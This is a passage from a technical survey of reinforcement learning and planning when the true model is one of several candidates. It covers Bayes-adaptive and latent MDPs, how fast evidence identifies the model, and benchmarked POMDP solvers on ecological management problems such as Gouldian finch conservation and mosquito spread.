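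In Hunt the Wumpus, a breeze means that at least one neighbouring cell contains a pit, so feeling one makes the pits in those cells dependent. Suppose the agent feels a breeze in its starting corner, and each of the two neighbouring cells had a 0.2 probability of containing a pit. The probability of at least one pit was 0.36, so each cell now has a 0.2/0.36 ≈ 0.56 probability of containing one. If the cells were still independent, both would contain pits with probability 0.31. The actual probability is 0.04/0.36 ≈ 0.11, so the agent has to keep track of combinations of pits instead of a separate probability for each cell.

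The value function may not split into separate parts even when the belief does. Suppose each of two boxes contains a prize worth 1, independently, with probabilities b_1 and b_2. If the agent can open both, the expected reward is b_1 + b_2, so it can evaluate each box separately. If it can open only one, the value is the larger of b_1 and b_2, which is not a sum of one function of b_1 and another of b_2. Opening the first box prevents the agent from opening the second, so the value of learning about one depends on the belief about the other. In RockSample, the robot's limited time links the rocks in the same way, because a trip to examine one rock delays the rest.

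The planner therefore still has to handle combinations of the separate beliefs. With eight independent facts and a 20-step grid for each probability, there are 21^8, or about 38 billion, combinations. This is far fewer than the roughly 10^30 points in a 20-step grid over all beliefs about 256 candidates, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of facts.

### Infinitely many candidates

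In the limit, a growing list of candidates becomes a continuous range of models. This is the usual setting for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which every transition probability may be unknown. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) builds on Duff's 2002 treatment of the problem as a POMDP.

The belief itself is easy to maintain. For each state s and action a, the agent has a Dirichlet distribution with one positive number n(s,a,s') for each possible next state s'. After a transition from s to s' under a, it adds 1 to n(s,a,s'). Its predicted probability of s' is that number divided by the sum of the numbers for s and a. For example, if there are two possible next states and both numbers start at 1, three transitions to the first and one to the second change the numbers to 4 and 2, so the predicted probability of the first is 2/3.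 The distributions for different states and actions remain independent, so the belief is always their product.

The difficulty is in the value function. With a continuous range of models, a plan's alpha-vector becomes a function of the unknown probabilities, and Poupart and colleagues proved that this function is a polynomial. In the two-action example, let θ be the unknown probability that the risky action pays 1. The plan that tries the risky action, repeats it after a success and plays safe after a failure is worth

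θ + θ × θ + (1 − θ) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4θ + θ².

The plan's value is 1.56 at θ = 0.8 and 0.72 at θ = 0.2, which were the two entries of its alpha-vector when there were only two candidates. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the plan's expected value is 0.6 + 0.2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.13. Playing safe twice gives 1.2, so the agent should do that instead.

In larger problems, a plan's polynomial can involve all the unknown probabilities, because the plan's path can pass through any state. Each backup multiplies the number of terms by up to the number of states. With five states, ten backups can produce almost ten million terms. Poupart and colleagues' Beetle algorithm avoids this growth by replacing each new polynomial with a combination of a fixed set of simpler functions, but the approximation loses some accuracy.

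The number of reachable beliefs also grows with the horizon. With two states and two actions, the agent counts eight kinds of transition. After 20 steps the eight counts add up to 20, so there are at most C(27,7) = 888,030 count vectors. From a given starting state, the agent can reach only 128,094 of them, because it can leave a state only as often as it has been there. The upper bound rises to about 63 million after 40 steps. With three states instead of two, it is about 16 billion after 20 steps.

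Prior knowledge can reduce these numbers. Poupart and colleagues point out that often only a few transition probabilities are unknown, or several are known to be equal, so the agent has fewer quantities to learn. In the two-action example the only unknown is θ, so after 20 risky attempts the agent can hold 21 possible beliefs, one for each possible number of successes.

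## How fast experience tells the candidates apart

Planning over beliefs is difficult only while the agent is unsure which candidate is true. Once it is nearly certain of one candidate, it can follow that candidate's optimal policy, which is quick to compute. How long the agent stays unsure depends on how much the candidates differ and on which actions it takes.

### The drift of the log-odds

Let m be the true candidate and k a rival. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio at every step, so the logarithm of the odds changes by addition:

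log [b'(m)/b'(k)] = log [b(m)/b(k)] + log [P_m(s'|s,a)/P_k(s'|s,a)].

Since m is true, the next state s' follows P_m, and the expected increase is

Σ_{s'} P_m(s'|s,a) log [P_m(s'|s,a)/P_k(s'|s,a)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero if the candidates predict the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is infinite if m allows an outcome that k rules out, because seeing that outcome once eliminates k. Over many steps, the expected increase is the sum of the divergences at the states and actions the agent passes through, so the speed of learning depends on the policy. (If rewards are informative, the pair (s', r) takes the place of s' here too.)

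In the two-action example, the safe action gives no evidence about which model is true. Each risky action adds 0.6 × log 4 ≈ 0.83 nats of evidence for the true model on average, whichever it is. If model 1 is true, an agent that always takes the risky action needs 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average to get two more successes than failures, which raises its belief in model 1 from 0.6 to 0.96.

The finch manager can rule out some experts much faster than others. Suppose Expert 3's invented forecast is right, so that boxes lift a Low population to High with probability 0.8. Each Low year with boxes then adds an average of 0.53 nats to the log-odds against Experts 1 and 4, who predicted 0.3, but only 0.09 nats to the log-odds against Expert 2, who predicted 0.6. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, or roughly six such years for Experts 1 and 4 and 33 for Expert 2. Boxes never distinguish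 Expert 1 from Expert 4, and doing nothing in a Low year doesn't distinguish any of the experts, since all four predicted 0.2.

### Whether any policy can identify the model

An agent may never become certain of the true candidate if the drift is positive only occasionally. For example, if the only informative action leads to a state from which the agent cannot return, it gets only one piece of evidence. Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, studied when some policy can identify the true candidate from a single history, with an error probability that falls to zero as the history grows.

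They measure how much two candidates overlap under a policy by the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

B = Σ_h √(P_1(h) P_2(h)),

where the sum runs over all histories h of a given length and P_m(h) is the probability of h under candidate m. B is 1 if the candidates give every history the same probability and 0 if no history is possible under both. It never increases as the history gets longer. If the agent starts with even odds and guesses the likelier candidate at the end, its error probability lies between B²/4 and B/2. Identification therefore succeeds in the long run exactly when B falls to zero. The prior does not affect this condition, provided it gives both candidates some probability.

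Each risky attempt in the two-action example multiplies B by 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. After ten attempts B is 0.107, so the error probability is at most 0.054, and its actual value is about 0.02. Repeating only the safe action leaves B at 1.

For two candidates, Duan and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether some policy makes B fall to zero, and constructs one if so. They extend the method to more than two candidates with a recursive search.

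### Separation

Under a stronger assumption, experience tells the candidates apart whatever policy the agent follows. A candidate set has separation δ if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two candidates are at least δ apart in total variation distance. When δ is positive, every action tests which candidate is correct. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this assumption helps an agent that knows the candidates and one that must learn them.

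Suppose the agent has seen W states, and so W−1 transitions, and picks the candidate with the highest posterior probability. The probability that it picks a wrong one is at most

M × exp(−δ²(W−1)/2).

The proof uses the same overlap B between two candidates. Each transition multiplies B by at most √(1−δ²), and therefore by at most exp(−δ²/2). This holds for every policy, because a policy chooses each action with the same probability under both candidates given the same history. Summing the probability of confusion over all pairs of candidates then gives a factor of at most M.

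Since the bound falls exponentially with W, the number of transitions needed grows only with the logarithm of M. For an error probability of 0.01, it is:

| Separation δ | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,060 | 1,337 | 2,308 |
| 0.3 | 118 | 149 | 257 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 38 | 65 |

At δ = 0.3, each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 15 steps. Halving δ has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of steps by four.

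The bound is conservative. For example, two candidates might predict a given next state with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, a gap of 0.3. If an agent starts with even prior odds and always picks the likelier candidate, its error falls to 0.01 after about 55 transitions, less than half of the 118 in the table.

The assumption is also strong. Neither running example meets it, because the safe action in one and doing nothing for a Low population in the other each have the same outcomes under every candidate, so δ is 0. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider weaker versions. One requires only that the overlap between candidates shrink at a known rate under every policy. It is enough to check this for deterministic policies that use only the current state and the time. Another version requires the overlap to shrink this way only under an optimal policy. Even this version excludes the two-action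 example when the optimal agent gives up on the risky action, because the overlap stays constant from then on.

### Remember for a while, then commit

Chen and colleagues analyse a simple planning method motivated by separation. For the first W steps, the agent's action may depend on everything it has seen. At step W it picks the most likely candidate, and from then on it follows that candidate's optimal policy and ignores further evidence.

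To find the best such policy, a program first solves the M candidates separately as ordinary MDPs, then works backwards through all histories of length W. If W is large enough for the error probability to be at most ε, and total reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy is within ε of the optimum. This is because the agent loses at most 1 by picking a wrong candidate, and no policy could do better from step W on if it picks the right one.

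There are about (SA)^W histories of length W, where W is around 2 log(M/ε)/δ², so the running time is about (SA)^W times a polynomial. The method needs the candidates to be separated only under some optimal policy.

For short lists of candidates, the planner is far worse than a grid over beliefs. If four finch forecasts were at least 0.3 apart for every state and action, W would be about 133 and there would be 8^133, or about 10^120, histories. Merging histories with the same transition counts still leaves up to about 10^20 cases, against 3,542 combinations of state and belief on the 20-step grid. The planner's advantage is that its running time grows more slowly with the number of candidates M, because its exponent contains log M where the grid's contains M.

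Chen and colleagues also show that a much faster method probably does not exist. Even with separation, a program that approximates the optimal value in time polynomial in M, S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ would prove that P = NP. A sharper result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can bring the exponent of A substantially below log(1/ε)/δ², or, as the number of candidates grows, below log M/(δ² log log M). These bounds nearly match the planner's exponent. They don't contradict the grid's polynomial time for a fixed number of candidates, because in the hard problems the number of candidates grows with the required precision.

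### Learning the candidates from many episodes

So far the agent has known what each candidate predicts. In a latent MDP, it must also learn those predictions over many episodes. Kwon and colleagues proved that it may need on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the optimum.

The hard case works like a combination lock, with a secret sequence of M actions and M equally likely candidates, all deterministic. In candidate 1, each right action moves the agent forward, any wrong action sends it to a dead end, and completing the sequence gives a reward of 1. The other candidates never give a reward. Each of them has one step that reverses candidate 1, so the right action leads to the dead end and any other action moves the agent forward. Before that step, every action moves the agent forward. After it, the transitions are the same as in candidate 1.

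With three candidates, one sends the agent to the dead end at the first step and another at the second, whatever the agent does. A third of the episodes therefore end at each of these steps and a third survive, so the agent learns from a wrong sequence of actions only that it is wrong. With ten actions there are 1,000 sequences to try, and even the right one gives the reward in only a third of the episodes. Chaining small trees of states together gives each step about SA/M effective actions, which produces the general bound. The factor 1/ε² comes from replacing the certain reward with a slightly biased coin flip.

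This example is hard only because the agent has to learn the candidates. An agent that already knew them would simply enter the sequence. Learning would be easy if the agent were told after each episode which candidate it had faced. It could then look only at episodes with candidate 1 and find the actions one at a time, in at most about 30 such episodes, instead of searching through 1,000 sequences. Kwon and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm given these labels can achieve regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes and only polynomially with M.

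Separation lets the agent infer these labels itself. The transitions in a long enough episode reveal which candidate governed it, so the agent can sort the episodes by candidate and estimate each candidate as an ordinary MDP. But sorting the episodes requires good estimates of the candidates, which in turn require sorted episodes, so Kwon and colleagues' method has to start from fairly accurate estimates. In their simulations with 7 candidates, 15 states and 3 actions, the method did as well as an agent with true labels when it started from good estimates, but settled on a wrong model and a worse policy when it started from poor ones. They also tested a way to get the first estimates from short episodes. This step used a million four-step episodes for a problem with only 3 candidates, 7 states and 2 actions, and it failed when the separation was below 0.1 in total variation distance.

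Chen and colleagues' algorithm does not need a good start. It keeps every set of candidates that fits the data reasonably well, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and follows that set's best policy for an episode. If the prediction was too high, the new data count as evidence against that set. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in M, S, A, H and 1/ε, provided the horizon is at least about log(MS/(εδ))/δ². Kwon and colleagues required a horizon proportional to 1/δ⁴, which at δ = 0.3 is 11 times as long, ignoring constants and logarithms.

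Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn from polynomially many episodes unless the horizon is at least a constant times log(M/ε)/δ², which is about the time needed to identify the candidate. To show this, they add a noisy signal to the combination lock and split each candidate into many versions with different signal distributions. Any two versions are δ apart, so the set meets the separation condition. But over a short episode, the versions of one candidate, taken together, produce almost the same signals as the versions of another, so the lock is as hard to learn as it was without the signal.

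The threshold is especially sharp if the first N states of an episode always rule out all but one candidate. Polynomially many episodes are then enough if the horizon is at least 2N, but not if it is much shorter. For their guarantee, Chen and colleagues divide the episode into two stretches, each long enough to reveal the candidate.

In *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) give the agent a weak hint about the candidate at the start of each episode, such as the limited information a dialogue system has about a new user. The hint removes the exponential dependence on M, but regret over K episodes then grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. Over a million episodes, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. Kwon and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate unless K is exponential in M. Without hints or separation,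 the exponential lower bound still holds, though *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* later introduced an algorithm with guarantees for general candidate sets.

### Two other measures of learning time

*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* defines the information horizon of a policy as the first step by which the belief has zero entropy, meaning complete certainty about which candidate is correct, in every situation the policy can reach. The information horizon of the problem, I, is the largest value over all policies. If I is finite, a program can plan over beliefs for only the first I steps and solve the M candidates as ordinary MDPs for the remaining H − I. With H = 1,000 and I = 10, it plans over beliefs for 10 steps instead of 1,000.

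I is rarely finite. If all candidates allow the same transitions, the belief never reaches a corner and I is infinite. I is also infinite if even one policy can keep the belief from reaching a corner. A finite I essentially means that the first N states always rule out all candidates but one.

Merging beliefs within a distance d of each other can make I finite, because nearly certain beliefs are then treated as certain. The resulting loss in expected reward, measured from the first step, is at most 4d(H−1)H². For H = 20 this bound is 30,400d, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires d to be at most about 0.00003. The planner must also know I in advance.

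Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows the true environment is one of M arbitrary models, which need not be MDPs. With high probability, their algorithm acts near-optimally on all but about M log² M steps. They also give a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors.

This count is nearly proportional to M, while in the separated case it grows only with log M, because without separation each experiment may test only one candidate. Suppose a machine has 1,024 buttons, only one of which gives a reward, and there is one candidate for each button. Each failed press rules out one candidate, so the agent needs about 512 presses on average to find the right button. Under the separation bound with δ = 0.3, 257 transitions are enough to choose among 1,024 candidates with an error of 0.01, and doubling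 the number of candidates adds only 15 transitions.

### When identifying the model is the goal

Sometimes the agent wants to know which candidate is true for its own sake. In Wu and colleagues' diagnosis problem, a diagnosis requires a belief of at least one minus the error rate the doctor will accept for that disease. The doctor can also require the beliefs along the way to stay within a safe region, for example so that the diagnosis comes before the disease is advanced. The exact method lists every reachable belief and running cost, and the list grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second method that samples possible futures and takes more samples for the tests that look promising.

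The two-action example shows how this goal changes behaviour. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in model 1 and must reach 0.95 in either model. It has to take the risky action until successes lead by two or failures lead by three. If model 2 is true, this takes 4.5 attempts on average and gives up about 1.8 in reward compared with always taking the safe action. An agent that maximises reward with γ = 0.9 stops taking the risky action as soon as failures lead by one, which takes 1.7 attempts on average and gives up about 0.7. If model 1 is true, the agent that must reach 0.95 settles on the wrong model only 1.5% of the time, whereas the reward-maximising agent abandons the better action a quarter of the time.

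Dagan, Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs*, consider an operator who notices that a drone or satellite is behaving strangely and has a few hypotheses about why. The agent should find the right hypothesis while continuing its normal task. Its reward is the task's reward plus a one-time bonus, weighted by w, for reaching a set level of confidence before a deadline.

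In one simulation, a sensor tracks three moving objects and can take an accurate measurement of only one at a time. The operator suspects that the third object is not moving as assumed and considers three models of its motion. The agent has to reach a probability of 0.8 for one of them within 30 steps. Over 50 runs for each method, the results were:

| Bonus | Task reward | Steps to decide | Right model identified in time |
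|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 30.5 | 34% |
| For deciding in time (w = 50) | 51.3 | 12.2 | 84% |
| For lower entropy (w = 50) | 46.0 | 14.2 | 76% |

The bonus for a timely decision raised the success rate by 50 percentage points and reduced the task reward by 3%. The two bonuses' success rates differ by only four runs out of 50, which could be chance, but the gap in task reward is clearer. An entropy bonus keeps rewarding information after the agent has decided, so the agent keeps experimenting. In a second simulation, with five satellites, this led to an average of 37 changes to the observation plan instead of 14. Without a bonus, the agent never identified the cause of the satellite's odd behaviour, because nothing in its normal task depended on it.

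### Telling apart only what matters

An agent that maximises reward only needs to distinguish between candidates with different optimal actions. If only Experts 1 and 4 were left and they recommended the same management in every state, knowing which was right would not help the finch manager. The separation δ depends on every pair of candidates, whether or not their optimal actions differ, so it can greatly exaggerate how much such an agent has to learn. As two candidates become nearly identical, δ approaches zero and the bound on W goes to infinity, even if confusing them does no harm.

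Confusing two nearly identical candidates usually does little harm over short horizons. Suppose two candidates have the same rewards, and their next-state distributions never differ by more than η. Over H steps, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ηH, so following the optimal policy of the wrong one loses at most a fraction 2ηH of the largest possible total reward. With η = 0.001 and H = 50, that fraction is a tenth. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) compares planning with the true wind to ignoring the wind in a simulation where the wind is hidden, and finds little benefit from modelling the wind when its strength barely changes the transitions.

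A difference of δ at every step can begin to matter after about 1/δ steps, but the agent may need about 1/δ² steps to detect it. For δ = 0.01, that is 100 and 10,000 steps. Horizons between these two lengths are difficult because the difference can affect the total reward while the agent is still unsure which candidate it faces, so it has to act well under several candidates at once. The agent can ignore the difference in a much shorter problem, and in a much longer one it can identify the true candidate early enough to use what it has learned for most of the horizon.

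## Solvers and their measured performance

Solvers find a plan over beliefs for an agent that must act well under several candidate models. Exact solvers compute every useful alpha-vector. Approximate solvers compute values at selected beliefs, search forward from the current belief, or train a neural network to choose actions.

### Exact methods

An exact solver that forms every combination of old vectors before discarding the useless ones soon runs out of memory. Incremental pruning (1997) discards useless vectors along the way. For each state and action, it takes the possible next states one at a time. It multiplies each entry of each old vector for that next state by the probability that the corresponding candidate model gives to the transition. It then adds the resulting vectors to the sums built so far, in every combination, and prunes before moving to the next one.

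In the two-action example, the two outcomes of the risky action serve as the next states. With one decision left after the trial, a success contributes (0.48, 0.12) if the agent then plays safe and (0.64, 0.04) if it takes the risky action again. A failure contributes (0.12, 0.48) or (0.16, 0.16) for the same two choices. Adding one vector from each pair to the immediate reward (0.8, 0.2) gives the value vectors of the four plans that begin with the risky action.

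Early pruning matters when there are many next states. If each of the 81 next states in the larger finch problem has two useful vectors, there are 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, combinations for each action. But with two candidates, each next state contributes a convex function of b with at most one bend, and a sum of such functions bends only where one of its terms does, so at most 82 vectors per action can survive pruning. With more candidates, the bends become lines or planes that cross, and the number of surviving vectors can grow much faster.

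MO-IP, the version for mixed observability, keeps a separate set of vectors for each visible state. Each vector has one entry per candidate model instead of one per state-model pair, so the linear programs used for pruning are much smaller.

### Belief grids with interpolation

Ecologists have usually approximated the beliefs with a grid of points. An updated belief rarely falls on a grid point, so the program writes it as a weighted average of nearby points and uses the weights as probabilities. For example, on a grid with steps of 0.05, a success in the two-action example moves the belief from 0.6 to 6/7, which lies one seventh of the way from 0.85 to 0.90. The program treats this as a move to 0.85 with probability 6/7 and to 0.90 with probability 1/7. The result is an ordinary MDP with finitely many states, which dynamic programming can solve.

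The method takes little computation on small problems. On the 20-step grid, the finch problem has 3,542 combinations of state and belief. For each combination, one sweep of the Bellman equation evaluates four actions and two next states, interpolating between at most four grid points. The whole sweep takes about 113,000 multiplications, compared with about 1.1 million for the version with 81 states and two experts. A few hundred sweeps would take a current computer a few seconds at most, although the guarantee on their accuracy would be weak. With more candidate models, regular grids become too large, and Chadès and colleagues add that irregular grids, which need fewer points, make interpolation computationally demanding.

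### Point-based methods

A point-based solver performs the backup only at chosen beliefs. For each action and next state, it updates the belief and finds the old vector that is best at the updated belief. It combines these choices into one new vector per action and keeps the one that is best at the chosen belief. Each chosen belief yields a single new vector, whereas the exact method tries every combination of old vectors.

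With two decisions left in the two-action example, a backup at b = 0.6 evaluates the beliefs 6/7 and 3/11. The best last action is risky at 6/7 and safe at 3/11, so the new vector for the risky action is (1.56, 0.72). The solver keeps this vector because its value at 0.6 is 1.224, compared with 1.2 for playing safe twice. Backups at 0.1 and 0.95 find the other two pieces of the value function, so three well-chosen beliefs are enough to solve this problem exactly.

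In the finch problem, the simplified backup for candidate sets has two terms per entry, compared with 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 in the general backup for mixed observability. Chadès and colleagues timed this simplification only in the exact solver, where it reduced the time only slightly, from 106.80 to 106.69 seconds, probably because pruning took up nearly all of that time.

Solvers differ mainly in how they choose beliefs to update. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) spreads them over the beliefs the agent can reach. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) explains that heuristic search value iteration keeps lower and upper bounds on the optimal value and uses the gap between them to guide its search. From the starting belief, it repeatedly picks the action with the highest upper bound and the outcome that leads to the most uncertain value. It stops going deeper at step t once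 the gap there is at most ε/γ^t, because discounting shrinks that gap to at most ε at the start. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it stops at step 10 if the gap is at most about 0.29. The solver then updates the bounds on its way back and repeats the search until the gap at the starting belief is below ε.

SARSOP, a solver from 2008 that is still in common use, works in a similar way and tries to sample only beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its output as a set of vectors, each labelled with an action. To use the policy, an agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule, finds the vector with the highest value at that belief, and takes that vector's action.

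Solvers get an upper bound by assuming the agent has extra information. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, an agent that learns the true model before acting earns 7.2 on average from b = 0.6, while the true optimum is about 6.71. Solvers usually start with the fast informed bound, which assumes the agent learns the hidden state one step late and gives 6.99 here. Because the value function is convex, lowering the bound at one belief can also lower it at others. If the solver lowers the bound at 0.6 to 6.75, the bound at 0.3 is at most 6.375, the midpoint between 6.75 and the exact value of 6 at b = 0.

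### The finch results

Chadès and colleagues ran five solvers on both versions of the finch problem, using a 2.40 GHz Core 2 computer with 3.45 GB of memory. For the exact solvers, the table gives the longest horizon they reached. The error is the change between the last two value functions, so it measures convergence, not distance from the optimum.

| Solver | 2 states, 4 experts | 81 states, 2 experts |
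|---|---|---|
| Incremental pruning | 5 decisions, 3,753 vectors, 349 s | 4 decisions, 1,181 vectors, 704 s |
| MO-IP | 5 decisions, 2,052 vectors, 107 s | 4 decisions, 218 vectors, 0.59 s |
| Grid | 26 backups, 4,402 vectors, 1,831 s, error 1.28 | 23 backups, 426 vectors, 1,849 s, error 3.84 |
| SARSOP | 25,153 vectors, 1,831 s, error 0.066 | 6,995 vectors, 423 s, error below 0.001 |
| MO-SARSOP | 38,137 vectors, 1,831 s, error 0.055 | 3,861 vectors, 19 s, error below 0.001 |

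Incremental pruning ran out of memory beyond five decisions on the first problem. With five decisions left, MO-IP kept only 2,052 vectors in all, when there could have been 4.6 × 10^18 for each visible state. But the number still grew too fast for a manager who plans over decades.

MO-SARSOP solved the problem with 162 state-model pairs to within 0.001 in 19 seconds, but on the problem with eight pairs its error was still 0.055 after half an hour. The larger problem has only two candidate models, so its belief is a single number, whereas the smaller one has four and a three-dimensional belief. The problems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates, but it agrees with the grid counts, which grow much faster with extra candidates than with extra visible states. Treating the state as visible also helped more on the larger problem, where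 MO-IP was about 1,200 times as fast as plain incremental pruning, compared with three times on the smaller one.

The grid solver that performed poorly came from a general POMDP toolbox and produced alpha-vectors, so it was apparently not the interpolating grid that ecologists use on the beliefs about the experts. By the count above, an interpolating grid would have handled both problems easily. The results therefore show that point-based solvers beat a general-purpose grid, but not how they compare with a specialised one on problems this small.

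With equal priors, the computed strategy begins with fire and grazing management, which Experts 1 and 4 favour. Chadès and colleagues then simulated the strategy with each expert's forecast as the truth. If Expert 2 is right, the strategy quickly finds the best action. If Expert 3 is right, the belief first moves towards Expert 2, because both experts predict a high success rate for cat control, so good years after cat control aren't enough to distinguish them. In the run they plot, the manager spends three of the first six years on fire and grazing management and three on cat control, which is the second-best action under Expert 3's forecast. From the seventh year, the manager puts up nesting boxes in all but one year, and the belief settles on Expert 3.

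If fire and grazing are the main threat, the strategy chooses the best action but has trouble identifying the true model, because Experts 1 and 4 both support that action and make similar predictions. Failing to tell them apart does no harm, because both lead to the same decisions.

### Starting from the corners

In 2017, Peron, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Fast-tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, proposed a better starting point for solvers that build alpha-vectors. The method has three steps:

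1. Solve each candidate alone as an ordinary MDP, which gives M policies.
2. Calculate what each policy earns under each of the other candidates.
3. For each visible state, collect each policy's M values into an alpha-vector, and take the highest vector at each belief as the lower bound.

For four finch experts, this means solving four small MDPs and running 12 policy evaluations, which gives eight vectors. The calculation takes polynomial time. The result is a lower bound because an agent that doesn't track beliefs could follow any one of these policies. The bound is exact at the corners, where the problem is an ordinary MDP.

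In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, the policy for model 1 always takes the risky action and has value vector (8, 2), while the policy for model 2 always plays safe and has value vector (6, 6). The lower bound is therefore the larger of 6 and 2 + 6b. At b = 0.6 it is 6, well below the optimum of 6.71, because neither policy learns. It is 0.23 too low at b = 0.9 and only 0.017 too low at b = 0.99. The error falls faster than the distance to the corner, and Peron and colleagues prove that this holds in general under two conditions. Each candidate's best action must be strictly better than the alternatives, or else have exactly the same effects under every candidate. Except along the edges of the simplex, the candidates must also agree on which events are possible. Near the corner, the optimal policy matches the likely candidate's policy for a long time, and discounting shrinks the effect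 of any later difference.

The main test concerned the Asian tiger mosquito, which carries several diseases and has infested the Torres Strait Islands but not mainland Australia. The manager can treat up to three islands at a time, lightly or strongly, to keep the mosquito off the mainland for as long as possible. It is uncertain how easily the mosquito spreads between islands and how well some treatments work. Expert data and published studies narrowed the possibilities to eight candidate models, each with a prior of 1/8. The visible state is the season and the list of infested islands. Each step lasts six months and earns 0.5 while the mainland is free of mosquitoes, so with γ = 0.999 the value is close to the expected number of years until the mosquito reaches the mainland.

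| Islands | Visible states | Actions | MO-SARSOP's own starting value | Starting value from the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 257 | 113 | 11.7 after 159 s | 16.7 after 165 s |
| 8 | 513 | 157 | 12.2 after 740 s | 17.4 after 771 s |
| 9 | 1,025 | 211 | 12.5 after 3,244 s | 17.4 after 3,316 s |

These times cover only the solver's preparation. Peron and colleagues stopped each run after an hour, and with nine islands preparation took most of that hour. They could not handle more than nine of the 17 inhabited islands, and all solvers converged very slowly. Perseus, another point-based solver, normally starts from a value of 0 on this problem. With the corner method, it started from 16.7 for seven islands, after 76 seconds.

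A value of 16.7 means the manager could choose one of the eight models' policies, follow it without ever learning, and still expect nearly 17 years before the mosquito reaches the mainland. The improvement over 11.7 therefore comes from better plans for known models, not from adaptive management. Peron and colleagues suggest checking the remaining gap to the upper bound, because a fixed policy is good enough when the gap is small and learning may help a lot when it is large.

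They also tested the method on at least six species of migratory shorebirds, where the gains were smaller. For one subspecies of red knot, the starting value rose from 6,906 to 6,947 and the preparation time fell from 717 to 592 seconds. For another, the starting value did not change, but the gap to the upper bound closed faster afterwards. MO-SARSOP's own start was already optimal for three species, and the computer ran out of memory on three others.

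### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

The finch timings are 14 years old and the mosquito timings are nine. An exact solver's work grows so quickly with the horizon that a computer a thousand times as fast may extend the solvable horizon by only a few decisions.

In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) ran SARSOP on two sizes of RockSample, a robot rock-sampling problem that is close to control under a set of candidate models. With three rocks (eight candidates), it finished in about a second. With eight rocks, the gap between its bounds on the optimal value was still 14% of the lower bound after an hour. The policy is probably better than that gap suggests, because after 20 minutes it scored at least 20.9, close to the 21.5 of the best offline planner in the POMDP-lite experiments. SARSOP finds a good policy fairly quickly but takes much longer to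 prove that no other policy is much better.

Krale and colleagues tried to speed up that proof with tighter upper bounds, computed for an imaginary agent that learns the hidden state two steps late instead of one. This cut the time for a small maintenance problem from 616 to 106 seconds but made almost no difference on the larger RockSample problem. They note that the new bounds gain little when all the uncertainty is in the initial state, which is the defining feature of a candidate set. Once the imaginary agent learns a fact that never changes, it always knows that fact, so the extra step of delay lowers the bound only slightly.

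Solvers have also become better at worst-case problems. Bovy and colleagues combine heuristic search value iteration with a linear program that looks for the prior under which the agent does worst. The Bayes-optimal value at that prior equals the best reward the agent can guarantee if it may choose at random between plans. In the two-action example with two decisions left, this value is 1.2, and playing safe twice guarantees it. Bovy and colleagues warn that the experts who supply the models must state rewards on the same scale, or the policy will favour the model of whichever expert used more extreme numbers.

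Brice and colleagues prove that a worst-case agent never needs to mix more than M deterministic plans, and they use exact finite-horizon planning to find the mixture. Their problems are harder than the finch problem because the state, as well as the model, is partly hidden. On one benchmark with 10 candidates and three decisions, their solver took 0.30 seconds, against 121.7 seconds for the exact method of Bovy and colleagues. It took 1,041 seconds with six decisions and did not finish within the time limit with seven. Each extra decision from three to six multiplied the time by about 15 on average. At that rate, a solver that is 400 times faster can plan only two or three more decisions in the same time.

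### Searching from the current belief

An online planner works only from the current state and belief. It looks ahead, chooses one action, and plans again after it sees the result. For the finch manager, looking five years ahead means going through (4 × 2)^5 = 32,768 paths, which is easy. Looking ten years ahead means going through about a billion.

Sparse sampling samples C random outcomes for each action instead of using all of them. With A actions, a tree of depth d then has about (A × C)^d nodes, regardless of the number of states. But two actions, five samples per action and a depth of 15 still give 10^15 nodes, so practical planners expand only promising parts of the tree.

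BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012, plans by simulating many futures. It draws one candidate from the current belief for each simulation and uses it throughout, so it never updates a belief inside the tree. The simulations still weight the evidence correctly. Suppose 100 simulations take the risky action at b = 0.6. About 60 use model 1 and produce 48 successes, and 40 use model 2 and produce 8. Of the 56 simulations that continue after a success, 48 use model 1, a share of 6/7, which is exactly the posterior. BAMCP favours actions that did well in earlier simulations and occasionally tries the others.

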